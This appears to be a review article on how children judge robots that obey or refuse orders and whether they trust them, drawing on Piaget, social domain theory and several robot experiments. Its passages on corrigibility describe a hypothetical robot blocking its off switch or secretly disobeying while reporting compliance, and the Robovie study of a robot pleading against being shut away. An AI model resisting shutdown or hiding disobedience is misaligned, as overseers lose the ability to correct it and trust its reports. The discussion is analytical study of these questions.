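# How children judge obedient and disobedient robots, and when they trust them

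## Obedience, trust and how psychologists study them in children

Research on how children judge obedient and disobedient robots draws on developmental psychology, which examines how thinking changes as children grow, and human–robot interaction, which examines how people deal with machines that move and speak. Researchers ask whether children think a robot can choose what it does, may refuse an order, and deserves blame for harm. They also ask whether children believe what a robot tells them. Most of the children studied are between three and twelve years old.

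A preschooler orders a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window, and the robot says no. The order is an example from an article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Whether the throw is harmful depends on what is outside. The ball may land harmlessly in a yard, or it may reach a busy street and make a driver swerve. The child may also be playing a trick, pretending to want a game of catch and then ducking so that the ball flies out. The laboratory behind the example gave its own robot a general rule that it may, but need not, refuse an order that could cause harm.

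Someone watching this scene can ask whether the robot could have done anything else, or whether its builders had decided on the refusal in advance. They can also ask whether refusing was right. If they imagine that the robot throws the ball and a car crashes, they have to divide the blame among the robot, the child who gave the order and the people who built the machine. The next time the robot warns that something is dangerous, the child has to decide whether to believe it. The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a robot with no choice can still do the right thing, and one that was right about the window may be wrong about the name of an animal.

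Maj and colleagues are among the few psychologists who have asked children directly about a robot that refuses to obey. Much of what we expect children to say is based on older studies of obedience between people, which did not test whether their findings apply to robots.

### Obedience between people

For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget questioned children about lies and the rules of marbles. He concluded that children hold two moralities, which develop roughly one after the other. The first comes from adult constraint. Young children feel what Piaget called unilateral respect, a one-way respect for adults, and any command from a person they respect becomes the start of a binding rule. "Right is to obey the will of the adult," he wrote of this morality. The second grows out of cooperation, as children deal with each other as equals and learn to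 consider another person's point of view.

Piaget also thought that children up to about seven or eight do not separate moral law from physical law. For example, they believe the sun stays away at night because it "is not allowed" to come out. A child who thinks like this would not find it odd for an object to obey. Piaget's case about parents was less rigorous than his case about children. He admitted that it would be difficult to study objectively how parents use their authority, and pointed instead to memoirs, novels, psychoanalysis and the scenes seen on trains on Sunday evenings.

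Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist influenced by Piaget, similarly thought that children up to about six understand wrong behaviour as little more than behaviour that adults punish. If Piaget and Kohlberg were right, a four-year-old should approve of a robot that obeys an adult and disapprove of one that refuses, whatever the order is.

William Damon's interviews with children of various ages in the 1970s were evidence against this. Gingo (2012) recounts them in *The Coordination of Social Contextual Features in Children's Use of and Reasoning*, a dissertation on honesty and deception. Damon found that even young children denied that parents had the authority to order unjust acts such as hitting or stealing. Children did see adults as unequal to them, because adults are stronger and have more experience. But Damon thought that children learned about fairness from dealing with other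 children, and that ideas of authority and justice therefore develop separately and can conflict from an early age.

Marta Laupa and Elliot Turiel then asked whose orders children accept. Their 1986 study and its successors, which Nobes and Pawson (2003) summarise in *Children's Understanding of Social Rules and Social Status*, showed that children consider what an order is about, as well as the position and knowledge of the person giving it. Children accepted orders from another child at school if a teacher had put that child in charge. They also thought authority depended on place. In a later study by Laupa and Turiel, children from kindergarten to sixth grade (about five to twelve years old) rejected a school principal's power to make a rule against fighting in a park, although the youngest thought the principal could still tell children there to stop. Laupa (1995), in *Children's Reasoning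 About Authority in Home and School Contexts*, asked 70 children in grades one to six about two kinds of command, one that settled a quarrel over turns and one that enforced a conventional rule. Children in this work recognised even a younger sibling's authority when adults had delegated it.

Tisak, Crane-Ross and colleagues (2000), in *Mothers' and Teachers' Home and School Rules*, studied whom children think a child should obey when a mother and a teacher disagree. They told stories to 95 preschoolers (aged three to five), first graders (about seven) and third graders (about nine). In one story, a mother says that her child may hit other children anywhere, and the teacher forbids it. About 90 per cent of the children said that the child should listen to the teacher. In another, the mother allows the child to drink juice out of a bowl and the teacher forbids it. When this happened at school,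 89 per cent sided with the teacher, but when it happened at home, the children split almost evenly between teacher and mother. The mother's permission therefore influenced children's judgments about behaviour at home much more for table manners than for hitting.

The older children's reasons were more mixed than this result suggests. When they explained their choice about hitting, 38 per cent spoke of the other child's welfare, but 32 per cent spoke of the adult's status and 25 per cent said that the behaviour was simply not appropriate. The design also made it easy for children to reject the permission to hit, because one adult always forbade the act and they could still side with that adult.

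*When Mom is Wrong*, a conference poster, removed that way out. It is also closer to the robot's position, because the mother gives an order, whereas the mother in Tisak's study gave permission. The poster's study presented 57 children aged four and five with stories in which a mother tells her child to do something, such as hit a friend. The children said whether it was all right for her to give the order and whether the child should obey it. They rejected orders to do harm and orders that went against ordinary social norms. Five-year-olds rejected such orders more often than four-year-olds did, while support for everyday orders was similar at both ages. The sample is small and covers only two years of age, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that young children respect whatever a parent says.

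Adult status still matters a good deal to children. Nobes and Pawson told 129 London children aged four to nine stories in which either adults or children invented, broke or changed rules. The children thought it less acceptable for a child to change a rule than for an adult, and they judged a child's attempt to change an adult's rule almost as illegitimate as an attempt to change a moral rule. Nobes and Pawson thought this offered another explanation for Piaget's findings, because Piaget had asked only about rules that came from elders. A six-year-old who says that nobody may change such a rule may not believe that rules are sacred, and may just be describing realistically how little say a six-year-old has. In the case of the ball and the window, the order comes from a preschooler, whose word other children would not rank very high to begin with.

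Judging a story is also different from obeying a person in the room. In *Children's Justifications for Their Adult and Peer Directed Compliant Behaviors*, observers watched preschoolers in their classrooms and, whenever the children complied with a request, asked them why. Children often explained their obedience to adults by what the authority had said or by the threat of punishment, much as Piaget described, but seldom gave such reasons for doing what another child asked. Part of the explanation may be that adults and peers asked for different things. Only 32 per cent of the things children did at an adult's request directly helped someone, compared with 76 per cent of what they did for their peers. A child asked to tidy up, for example, has less reason to mention another person's needs.

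Four-year-olds can depart from an adult's example, though, when it is plainly unfair. In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, an adult acted out a punishment with dolls and sometimes punished the wrong one. In those cases, the children usually moved the punishment to the doll that had behaved badly, even though children of this age strongly tend to copy what adults show them.

### Moral rules, conventional rules and orders to a robot

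Turiel explains this pattern with social domain theory, the view that children separate moral rules, which concern harm and fairness, from conventional rules, which depend on agreement or authority. Hitting another child breaks a moral rule, while wearing pyjamas to school breaks a conventional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes Turiel's test for telling them apart. A researcher tells the child a short story about, say, a boy who pushes another off a swing, and asks if this was wrong. If the child says yes, the researcher asks whether it would still be wrong if the principal said the school had no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country. Children treat the rule as moral if they say the act would be wrong in every case, and as conventional if they say the principal could allow it and other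 schools could decide for themselves. The researcher usually asks for reasons as well. Children tend to explain moral rules by the hurt to the victim, and conventional ones by custom, order or what the people in charge have said.

Most children make this distinction by age four. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reports that more than a hundred studies support this. According to the review, three-year-olds say hitting is wrong even if teachers or parents allow it, but accept calling a teacher by her first name if she agrees.

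If children judge robots in the same way, they should think that no one's order, not even a teacher's, makes it right for a robot to push a child off the swing. They should say that the robot ought to refuse, and that it would be wrong to obey. On Piaget's account, the youngest children would say the reverse. A harmful order from a respected adult is therefore the case that best separates the two theories.

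A harmless order gives no moral grounds for refusal. If a teacher asks a robot to hand out crayons, the only question is whether she has the authority to ask, and in her own classroom she does. Children should therefore expect the robot to comply and see a refusal as rude or wrong. A human child could sometimes also refuse because the matter is personal. Larry Nucci, a colleague of Turiel's, found that children and adolescents treat matters such as hobbies, hairstyles and the choice of friends as a person's own business, outside both moral and conventional rules. Social domain theory does not predict whether children would think any matters are personal for a robot.

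The prediction is least secure for an order that merely breaks a rule. In theory, a robot told to sing in a quiet corner of the classroom should obey the teacher, who can suspend her own rule, but not a child, who can't. The results with people are less clear-cut. The children in *When Mom is Wrong* rejected a mother's orders to break social norms, though in theory authorities should be able to suspend conventions. Nobes and Pawson likewise found no significant difference between moral rules and long-standing cultural conventions, such as saying "please", when they asked if people could change them. Young children may well side with a robot that refuses to break an ordinary rule, even when a grown-up tells it to.

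There are two reasons to doubt all of these predictions. First, Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that Turiel's definition of morality does not apply well across cultures, since people in many non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of offences as moral. Where respect for elders is a moral duty, a robot that refuses an old man's harmless request might seem worse than rude. Second, Turiel and his colleagues mostly used stories about clear cases, such as unprovoked hitting or chewing gum in class. Throwing a ball is neither wrong in itself nor against any convention, and it becomes a moral matter only for a child who thinks about whom it might hit in the street below. A four-year-old may therefore want the robot to throw the ball while firmly believing that robots should never hurt anyone.

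### Minds, blame, protection and trust

The theory also assumes that the robot is the kind of thing rules apply to. Whether children think so depends partly on mind perception, meaning which mental capacities people attribute to something. Researchers often divide these capacities into agency, the capacity to think and plan, and experience, the capacity to feel. A child might think the daycare robot has plenty of agency, because it worked out that the ball could cause an accident, but no experience.

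Belief in free choice is related to belief in agency but involves more. *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will*, a review that covers robots as well as people, examines whether children see an agent as acting of its own volition, responding sensibly to constraints, and deciding between alternatives. A robot can appear to plan even if a child thinks it could not have acted differently. The word "autonomous" has a narrower meaning and describes a robot that starts and directs its own actions, or is described as doing so, with no person steering it. A vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a room is autonomous in this sense, whether or not one thinks it chooses freely.

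Moral accountability means being a proper target of blame or praise for what one does. Moral standing means being something that others can wrong, and that therefore deserves protection from harm. People easily confuse the two, but a baby has moral standing without being morally accountable. It can be wronged, even though it would be unreasonable to blame it for breaking a cup. Robots might be the opposite case, if children blame a robot for causing a crash but don't think it deserves protection from harm.

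*Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects this difference to social domain theory. Conventional rules such as queuing coordinate what people do, and a robot can wait its turn or jump the queue just as a person can. Rules against harm depend on a victim who can suffer. Zeng and colleagues therefore expected preschoolers to hold robots and humans to the same conventional standards but to give humans stronger protection when lives are at stake. On this account, a child would see ordering a robot to damage itself, for example by walking off a table, as an order to do harm only if the child thinks the robot can be hurt.

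Trust involves a separate set of judgments. An informant is a person or machine that tells a child something the child cannot check at once, such as the name of an unfamiliar tool or that a street lies behind the wall. Selective trust is believing or asking one informant over another because of a difference between them. Psychologists have most often used a difference in past accuracy, typically by letting a child watch one informant name familiar objects correctly and another get them wrong. This kind of trust concerns what the robot says, and it may not match the child's approval of what the robot does. A child who resents the robot for keeping the ball may still ask it what a strange animal is called.

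### Refusing an order and resisting correction

A command refusal is an open refusal to do what a person has ordered, as when the daycare robot says it will not throw the ball. Disobedience is broader and covers any failure to carry out an order, if the observer thinks the failure is deliberate. A robot that silently rolls away from the window, or that hides the ball and says it threw it, has disobeyed without openly refusing. If the robot's arm jams, a child who knows about the jam will not call it disobedient, but a child who does not know may.

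Children already notice such differences between people. Gingo interviewed 120 children aged eight, ten and twelve about stories in which a parent or teacher gives a child an order, and the child argues against it without success, then disobeys and lies about it. The children judged the order, the disobedience and the lie separately. For some kinds of act, they endorsed both the disobedience and the lie. They also judged lies to parents differently from lies to teachers. These judgments show that a child can approve of a refusal and condemn the lie about it, or accept both, but we can't tell from them how children would judge a robot that lied to its teacher.

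Obeying commands is different from being corrigible. An AI system is corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it, change it or switch it off. After the robot refuses to throw the ball, the teacher may decide that it is too cautious and change its settings or switch it off. If the robot lets her, it is corrigible even though it refused a command. A robot that obeys every order to throw a ball or fetch a crayon, but blocks the teacher's hand whenever she reaches for the off switch, is not corrigible.

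Refusing a command and resisting correction overlap when the command is to stop. If the teacher says "switch yourself off" and the robot declines, it does both. If the preschooler says the same words, the case is less clear, because a preschooler is not responsible for the robot, and a robot that any passing child could shut down would be of little use to the daycare. A robot that secretly disobeys causes a different problem. It may never resist the off switch, but the teacher has no reason to use it if she believes the robot did everything she asked.

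A child may approve of the robot keeping the ball only because of the danger to the driver, so this approval doesn't show whether the child thinks the robot may stop the teacher from switching it off. To learn what children think about shutdown, researchers would have to include it in the story.

### The robots and the methods

Two robots, Nao and Robovie, recur in this research. The French company Aldebaran developed Nao, a humanoid about 58 centimetres tall, roughly waist-high to a four-year-old. It has arms, legs, a voice and a face that does not move. Robovie comes from ATR, a research institute in Japan. It is a little over a metre tall, rolls on wheels, and has jointed arms and a head with camera eyes.

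A robot's size may affect how children judge its refusals. *How do preschoolers and adults ascribe authority?* used videos in which one person helped another or refused to. Adults attributed more authority to the person who refused, while preschoolers attributed more to the taller person. The videos showed humans, so applying these findings to robots is a guess, but a useful one when reading experiments. The same refusal might seem bossy from Robovie and merely unhelpful from Nao, which is shorter. Adult readers may also interpret a refusal as a bid for power when a four-year-old would only think that the robot is not nice.

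Picture stories are the cheapest method and the easiest to control, because the researcher can change a single detail, such as who gives the order. Young children need help to express how wrong something is, so researchers use pictures instead of numbers. Tisak and colleagues had children point to line drawings that stood for a little wrong, medium wrong and very wrong. In the first experiment by Zeng and colleagues, 36 kindergarten children in Changsha, China, with an average age of 5.7 years, looked at drawings of a vehicle heading for humans or robots that had earlier kept or broken a rule. They decided whether to press a switch that would send the vehicle down another road, and then rated their own decision on a row of seven faces, from very unhappy to very happy. Beforehand, the children practised with the scales and retold the stories about who had behaved well, and only those who passed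 these checks went on. The checks make the ratings more meaningful, but they also limit the results to children who could follow a fairly demanding task, with 32 dilemmas in about ten minutes.

Long sets of stories tire children out. In the London study only 34 of the 129 children got through all 24 stories, and the researchers stopped interviews early when attention faded. The wording of a question can matter even more. Nobes and Pawson cite a 1983 experiment in which Davidson, Turiel and Black asked children, "Is it all right to change this rule?" For conventional rules 89 per cent of the answers were yes, and for moral rules 18 per cent. When the question was instead whether the children themselves could get the rule changed, only 7 per cent of the answers were yes for both kinds of rule, so the difference between them, which is central to the theory, disappeared. Wording could have a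 similar effect in robot studies. A five-year-old may take "Is it all right for the robot to say no?" as a question about manners, and "Can the robot say no?" as a question about what the machine is able to do.

Videos show every child the same robot doing the same thing, but only on a screen. In a live session the robot is in the room, and researchers can record what children do as well as what they say. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* notes that from about three years of age children protest without prompting when someone breaks the rules of a simple game or harms another person. Researchers can record such protests without a rating scale, and children are unlikely to protest just to please the experimenter.

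Live sessions often use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that the participant believes is acting on its own. The operator listens to the child through a microphone and chooses the robot's next line or movement, usually from a script. This lets the robot refuse at the right moment and in the right words every time, even when a child mumbles or wanders off. But because a person controls the timing, children might judge an autonomous robot differently. The method also fails if the child guesses that someone is controlling the robot, so careful researchers ask about that afterwards.

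Interviews let children explain their answers, and the explanation can show that a yes or no meant something other than it seemed to. A child who says that the robot should not throw the ball may be worried about the driver, or may not want to lose the ball. But the youngest children explain little. Tisak and colleagues did not ask preschoolers for their reasons, because earlier work had shown that these are hard to obtain, so the reasons in their study come only from children of about six and over.

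Most comparisons between ages, including those of Tisak and colleagues and of Nobes and Pawson, come from cross-sectional studies, which compare people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people as they grow. This is a modest weakness in studies of rules about hitting, which has not changed much, but a more serious one in studies of robots and talking machines, which have. A ten-year-old and a four-year-old in the same experiment differ by six years of growing up, but they also first heard a machine answer them at different ages, and researchers cannot separate the two effects with a cross-sectional study.

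## Experiments in which a robot refuses or objects

Researchers have seldom let children watch a robot say no to a person. When they have, they have mostly measured how much of a mind the children think the robot has, or what the children do next, and have rarely asked the children whether the robot was right.

### Refusing a harmless request

Maj, Grzybowicz and Kopeć (2024), in *No, I Won't Do That*, staged a robot's refusal for schoolchildren at free workshops in a Warsaw technology centre. They analysed answers from 185 children (95 girls, 86 boys and 4 who gave another gender or none). The article describes the sample as aged 8 to 12, but its results compare groups aged 7–9 and 10–12.

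The children sat in a classroom facing Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall with a tablet on its chest. A researcher stood beside the robot and introduced it as either Ada or Adam. A colleague controlled the robot from the back of the room, out of the children's sight. The researcher asked the robot to imitate a cat. In the submissive version, the robot agreed and acted out a cat with movements and sounds. In the assertive version, it answered, "No, I won't show a cat! But I can show a dog", and acted out a dog. The robot refused only this once, and the demonstration took no more than five minutes.

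Each child then used a tablet to ask the robot for another animal, and could word this as a polite request ("Please show", "Can you show") or a command ("Show", "You must show"). Afterwards, the children answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the robot's mind, five each on its senses, its emotions, its intentions and desires, its imagination, and its knowledge and thinking. These included whether the robot could smell, be scared, prefer one thing to another, tell a lie or make a decision.

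Children who had seen the robot refuse said yes to an average of 17.96 questions, compared with 16.30 among those who had seen it comply. The gap was widest for intentions and desires, where the averages were 3.84 and 3.17 out of five. It was smaller for the senses and imagination, and there was no reliable difference for emotions or for knowledge and thinking. The knowledge and thinking questions included one about making decisions. The article does not report that question separately, but the result for the group gives little sign that the refusal made children think the robot was better at deciding.

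The result for desires is less surprising given that one of the five questions asks whether the robot might prefer one thing to another, and these children had just watched it turn down a cat in favour of a dog. Maj and colleagues also point out that thinking up a substitute may itself look clever, and that it made the exchange longer. If the robot had refused and then done nothing, children might have been less inclined to think it had wishes and more inclined to think it was faulty.

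Children seem to react differently to a robot's faults than to its refusals. In *Calling for Backup* (2026), 59 children aged eight to ten talked to a robot that failed to understand them three times in a row. They reworded their requests and changed their tone, and some ignored the robot for a while or went to find an adult, but the errors did not change how they perceived it. Together with the Warsaw result, this suggests that children see more mind in a robot that refuses to do something than in one that is unable to. The comparison is tentative because the two experiments used different situations and measures.

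Age made a larger difference than the refusal did. Children aged 7–9 said yes to 18.05 questions on average, and those aged 10–12 to 15.61. The gap was widest for emotions (4.10 against 3.17 out of five), but the younger children also said yes more often to questions about the senses and imagination. The age groups did not differ reliably on desires or on knowledge and thinking. Maj and colleagues suggest that older children know enough about machines to rule out that they can smell or be happy, but not enough to judge whether they can want or learn. They did not report whether the refusal affected the two age groups differently.

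When the children asked for their own animal, 33 per cent of those who had seen the refusal used a command, compared with 17.2 per cent of those who had not. Most children in both groups were polite, and politeness did not vary with age. The robot's name made about as much difference as its behaviour, as 34.9 per cent of children used a command when it was called Ada and 16.3 per cent when it was called Adam.

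The robot's refusal led children to attribute more mental states to it and to give it more commands, but seeing it as more of a person and resenting its rudeness probably doesn't explain the extra commands. Across the whole sample, children who attributed more mental states to the robot used fewer commands (17.8 per cent) than those who attributed fewer (33 per cent). Maj and colleagues offer two other explanations. The children may have copied the robot's blunt manner, or they may have expected another refusal and pushed harder, as they might with a reluctant person. Testing a robot that refuses politely would help decide between these, because children who copy it should be polite in return.

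Neither explanation requires the child to disapprove of the refusal. The request had no moral content, because imitating a dog instead of a cat hurts nobody and breaks no rule. Social domain theory predicts that children will find such a refusal rude or wrong. The extra commands are compatible with that, but nobody asked the children whether the robot should have imitated a cat. Nobody measured trust either, and a child who says that the robot is able to lie may still believe everything it says. Maj and colleagues also predicted that the refusal would strengthen children's belief in the robot's rights, but none of the 25 questions is about rights.

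Younger children might not notice that a robot is disobeying. *The Robot Who Knew Too Much*, an article about children's conversations with a robot, describes an earlier experiment in which a robot sometimes got lost or disobeyed commands while playing with four- and five-year-olds. The children recognised only some of the misbehaviour and stayed engaged in the game. They also credited the robot with less advanced thinking than the experimenters had expected, so the Warsaw finding may not hold for preschoolers.

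### Objecting to being put away

Pepper's refusal was brief and cheerful, but Robovie protested far more emotionally in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, a 2012 experiment by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues at the University of Washington. Ninety children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, spent about 15 minutes with the robot, which a hidden operator controlled. Robovie shook hands, talked about coral at an aquarium, asked for help with a ball that lay in its way, and played the guessing game I Spy. When it asked for a hug, 94 per cent of the children gave it one. Before the protest, the children also saw Robovie disagree with the experimenter about where a coral came from, and the experimenter conceded that the robot was right.

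While Robovie was guessing in the game, a second experimenter came in and told the robot to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair, as it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that the remark hurt its feelings and asked to keep playing. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet", and pleaded once more before going in.

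Kahn and colleagues recorded a minimal spoken response from only 1 per cent of the children during this scene and a fuller one from 3 per cent, while 58 per cent looked towards the first experimenter. Much younger children often protest when someone breaks the rules of a game, but these children were visitors in a laboratory where two adults were in charge, so their silence is weak evidence that they approved. Because they stayed silent, what they said afterwards may also be a poor guide to what they would do for a robot.

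The first experimenter then interviewed each child for 50 minutes. The table gives the percentage in each age group who gave each answer.

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93 | 73 | 70 |
| Robovie was interested in the aquarium | 90 | 73 | 63 |
| Robovie can be sad | 70 | 73 | 46 |
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 |
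| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Putting Robovie in the closet was not all right | 57 | 70 | 37 |
| Stopping Robovie's turn was not all right | 70 | 93 | 57 |
| Robovie was right that this was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 53 | 27 | 20 |
| Robovie should be paid for teaching | 50 | 50 | 24 |

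With 30 children in each group, one child changes a percentage by about three points, so small differences between ages mean little. Kahn and colleagues tested age differences on scales that combined several answers. On the moral scale, the 15-year-olds scored lower than both younger groups. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* also reports this decline with age. The 9- and 12-year-olds did not differ reliably on any scale.

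Children of the same age also disagreed more than the averages show. Kahn and colleagues grouped the children by their patterns of answers. One group, which gave the robot moderate to low scores for its mind, social qualities and moral standing, included 14 of the 15-year-olds but only six of the 9-year-olds and five of the 12-year-olds. Another eight children, spread across the three ages, scored the robot high on moral standing but moderate to low on mind, so their objections to how people treated Robovie did not depend on seeing much of a mind in it.

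Across all ages, 54 per cent of the children said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98 per cent for a person in a similar situation. Every child thought it was all right to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues also applied Turiel's stricter test, which required the child to condemn the act even in a country where it was common, and to give fairness or someone's welfare as the reason. For Robovie, 31 per cent met this test, compared with 74 per cent for a person. Many of the children who objected to putting the robot in the closet were therefore not treating it as a clear moral wrong.

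The answers about liberty depended heavily on the question. Few children denied that a person could own or sell Robovie. But Kahn and colleagues also asked them to imagine that aliens arrive on an Earth without people and find only robots like Robovie. Here, 63 per cent said that it was not all right for the aliens to sell the robot, and 72 per cent that it was not all right to make it their maid and worker. Children may be stricter with aliens than with people, but the wording also changed, from whether a person "can" sell Robovie to whether selling it is "all right". A twelve-year-old who knows that shops sell robots may answer yes to the first question without making a moral judgment. The low figures for liberty are therefore weak evidence that children think a robot ought to serve whoever owns it.

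The study also had no comparison group that saw Robovie roll silently into the closet. Every child heard it object, so we can't tell how much the protest changed anyone's mind. The robot had also spent a quarter of an hour being friendly. It had told the children that it was scared, so a child who explains that the closet frightened Robovie may be repeating what the robot said.

Most of the children probably meant what they said and were not just playing along, even if the robot's script had suggested some of it to them. Kahn and colleagues discuss a version of the objection that children were playing along, from Herbert Clark, who compared robots to characters in a play, with whom an audience becomes involved without mistaking them for real people. They reply that the children kept to their views through a long interview in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them. They also cite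 Rachel Severson, who asked children aged seven and ten whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel their touch. Those who attributed social and moral qualities to the dinosaur were not pretending, although the same question revealed pretence about a stuffed dog. In the Robovie study itself, 81 per cent of the children rejected the suggestion that a person at a computer was controlling the robot.

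But the children were judging the experimenter. Robovie argued and pleaded, then let the experimenter lead it into the closet, so it objected to the order without disobeying it. The 88 per cent of children who agreed with its complaint about the game came closest to taking its side, but even they may not have thought it could stay at the table. No one asked the children whether Robovie could have refused to go.

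Putting the robot in the closet is somewhat like switching it off, because the people responsible for it made the decision. Most of the 9- and 12-year-olds objected, which suggests that a robot's pleading could make children less willing to let adults control it. To test this, researchers would have to ask about a robot that resists, and give the adults a better reason than having no more use for it, such as needing to repair it.

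A child may trust Robovie to keep a secret without believing what it says about coral, so answers to the question about secrets do not show whether children believed the robot. Since every child answered after the same protest, the answers also cannot show whether objecting made the robot seem more or less trustworthy.

Kahn and colleagues considered robots that refuse children's orders. They imagined a robot that looks after an eight-year-old every afternoon and fetches water or plays cards on command. This might get the child used to being a master and deprive him of arguments with equals, which Piaget and Kohlberg believed teach children morality. A robot that objected would avoid this, but if it objected as Robovie did, it would claim feelings that robots do not have. Kahn and colleagues offered no easy answer to this problem, but it is less severe for many refusals. The daycare robot,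 for example, can truthfully say that the ball might hit a car without claiming that the order hurt its feelings.

### Anger at children who block the way

*Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) describes an experiment in Kyoto in which the robot gave orders and the children disobeyed them. The aim was to stop children from blocking robots that work in public places. Twenty-three children aged seven to nine each met a patrolling Robovie four times, for six minutes at a time, during breaks from arithmetic. The robot wore a different hat and name tag each time so that it would seem to be a different robot. A student assistant stood in the robot's way to show how it reacted, invited the child to do the same, and then withdrew to a corner.

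When someone blocked its path, the robot asked the person to move. In one of the four sessions, it just kept asking. In the others, it acted angry in one of three ways. The furious version spoke louder, faster and at a higher pitch, swung its arm and turned from side to side. The quiet version looked down, lowered its pitch and moved its arm as if clenching a fist. The scolding version pointed at the child and lectured, deliberately using words that were a little too hard.

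The robot's anger was a score from 0 to 100 that rose by two points for every second that someone blocked it and fell by half a point for every second that its way was clear. Mild anger began at 65 and strong anger at 95. A child who stood still in front of a calm robot would see mild anger after about 33 seconds and strong anger after about 48. If the child stepped aside when the score was 100, the robot would take 70 seconds to calm down.

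Only fury reliably reduced the number of times children blocked the robot. Once the assistant had withdrawn, they blocked the furious robot 2.91 times on average, compared with 4.65 times for the robot that just kept asking. Quiet anger and scolding had no reliable effect on this number, and no kind of anger reliably shortened the total time children spent in the robot's way. The article's test statistic for the overall effect on the number of obstructions does not match the probability printed beside it, so the averages are more trustworthy than the statistics. Four children blocked the robot for less than ten seconds in total across all four sessions, while others carried on for a long time however angry it became.

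Nishiwaki and colleagues expected scolding to work best, because earlier research suggested that people are less likely to abuse a robot that seems intelligent. The children rated the scolding robot as more intelligent than the furious or the quiet one, but they did not give way to it more often.

In interviews afterwards, nine children called the furious robot scary, which may explain why fury worked. None said this of the calm robot, which 14 described as kind or polite. Fear did not always deter children, however, since 13 said that the robot's behaviour made them curious or amused them. One felt sorry for the robot but added, "I give priority to curiosity". Nishiwaki and colleagues suspected that fear kept children away but had not measured it. A child may back off from a frightening robot without thinking that it has any right to be angry, especially when an adult has just invited the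 child to stand in its way.

### The missing comparison: harmful and harmless orders

We still don't know whether children think better of a refusal when the order is harmful. To find out, researchers would have to vary both whether the order is harmful and whether the robot obeys it. No published experiment appears to have done this and measured children's judgments of the robot or their trust in it, although we could easily have missed a thesis or conference poster. Zeng and colleagues varied whether robots kept or broke rules, but nobody ordered the robots to do so. In the dissertation *Children's psychological and moral attributions to a humanoid robot*, children aged five and seven watched a robot destroy a block tower that another child had supposedly built. The robot always destroyed the tower, so the children never saw it refuse.

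The missing experiment needs four versions of a story, and the daycare robot with its ball can supply them.

| The teacher's order | The robot obeys | The robot refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless: roll the ball to a child on the rug | It rolls the ball | It says no and keeps the ball |
| Harmful: throw the ball out of the window above a busy street | It throws the ball | It says no and keeps the ball |

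Suppose that children rate what the robot did on a row of seven faces. For each order, researchers can subtract the obedient robot's average rating from the refusing robot's. If young children simply respect adult commands, as Piaget thought, both differences should be negative and about equal. According to social domain theory, the difference should be negative for the harmless order and positive for the harmful one. In an invented example, refusal might score 3 and obedience 6 for the harmless order, a difference of −3, and refusal might score 6 and obedience 2 for the harmful order, a difference of +4. The seven-point gap between these differences would show that children were considering what the teacher asked for. A study of the harmful order alone could not show this, because children who approved of that refusal might like any robot that refuses a teacher's order.

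The robot should refuse in the same words each time and offer no substitute, to avoid repeating the Warsaw problem with the dog. All four versions should mention the cars in the street. The film should stop before the ball lands, or children may judge the crash instead of the robot's decision. Two further versions, in which the robot throws or rolls the ball without any order, would show whether children think an order excuses the robot.

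Children would have to watch someone else give the harmful order. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes the same constraint in research with adults, who watched scripted videos because the researchers could not ethically make them ask a robot to do something they believed to be immoral. A child whose own order the robot has refused may be much less forgiving than a bystander, and Maj and colleagues recommend studying that situation too. Researchers could do so safely with harmless orders.

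Researchers could measure trust by showing a child two identical robots, one that has obeyed the teacher and one that has refused. The child would then choose which one to ask for the name of an unfamiliar tool, and which to ask whether a game is safe. In *The Minds That Matter*, a set of studies with 287 six- to nine-year-olds, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) gave children similar choices between identical-looking robots described as having different mental capacities. For factual questions, children trusted a robot that could think and perceive over one with social and emotional capacities, but not in a social context.

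This makes it hard to predict how a refusal would affect trust. In Warsaw, the refusal mainly led children to attribute more wishes to the robot, but not more knowledge, so it may not affect whom they ask about a tool. But *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that children trusted a robot more after it had asked them for help. A robot that refuses to throw a ball into traffic might similarly gain trust on questions of safety. If children also preferred to ask the robot that refused the harmless order, they would be responding more to its independence than to its judgment.

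The experiment would need to be larger than those in Warsaw and Kyoto, and include younger children. Dividing the 185 children in the Warsaw study among four stories and two age groups would leave only about 23 for each combination of story and age group. The predictions of Piaget's account and social domain theory differ most for four- and five-year-olds, but none of the children in Warsaw, Washington or Kyoto was under seven. With preschoolers, the experimenter should first ask whether the robot did what the teacher said, since children of that age can fail to notice that a robot disobeyed.

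The same story could also be used to study how children think a robot should respond to correction. After the robot refuses, the teacher would reach for its off switch, and the experimenter would ask the children whether the robot should let her turn it off.

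## Experiments on whether a robot could have chosen otherwise, and who is to blame

Praise for obeying and blame for disobeying both assume that the agent could have acted differently. The daycare robot deserves credit for refusing to throw the ball only if it could have thrown it. A child who thinks the robot's builders decided its answer in advance may still be glad that it refused, but has no reason to thank it.

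Philosophers disagree about how strict this condition is. Compatibilists hold that people can choose freely even if earlier causes determined what they would do. Some say it is enough that people respond to reasons. A child who thinks a programmed robot can choose could therefore believe either that it can go against its program or that following a program can still be choosing.

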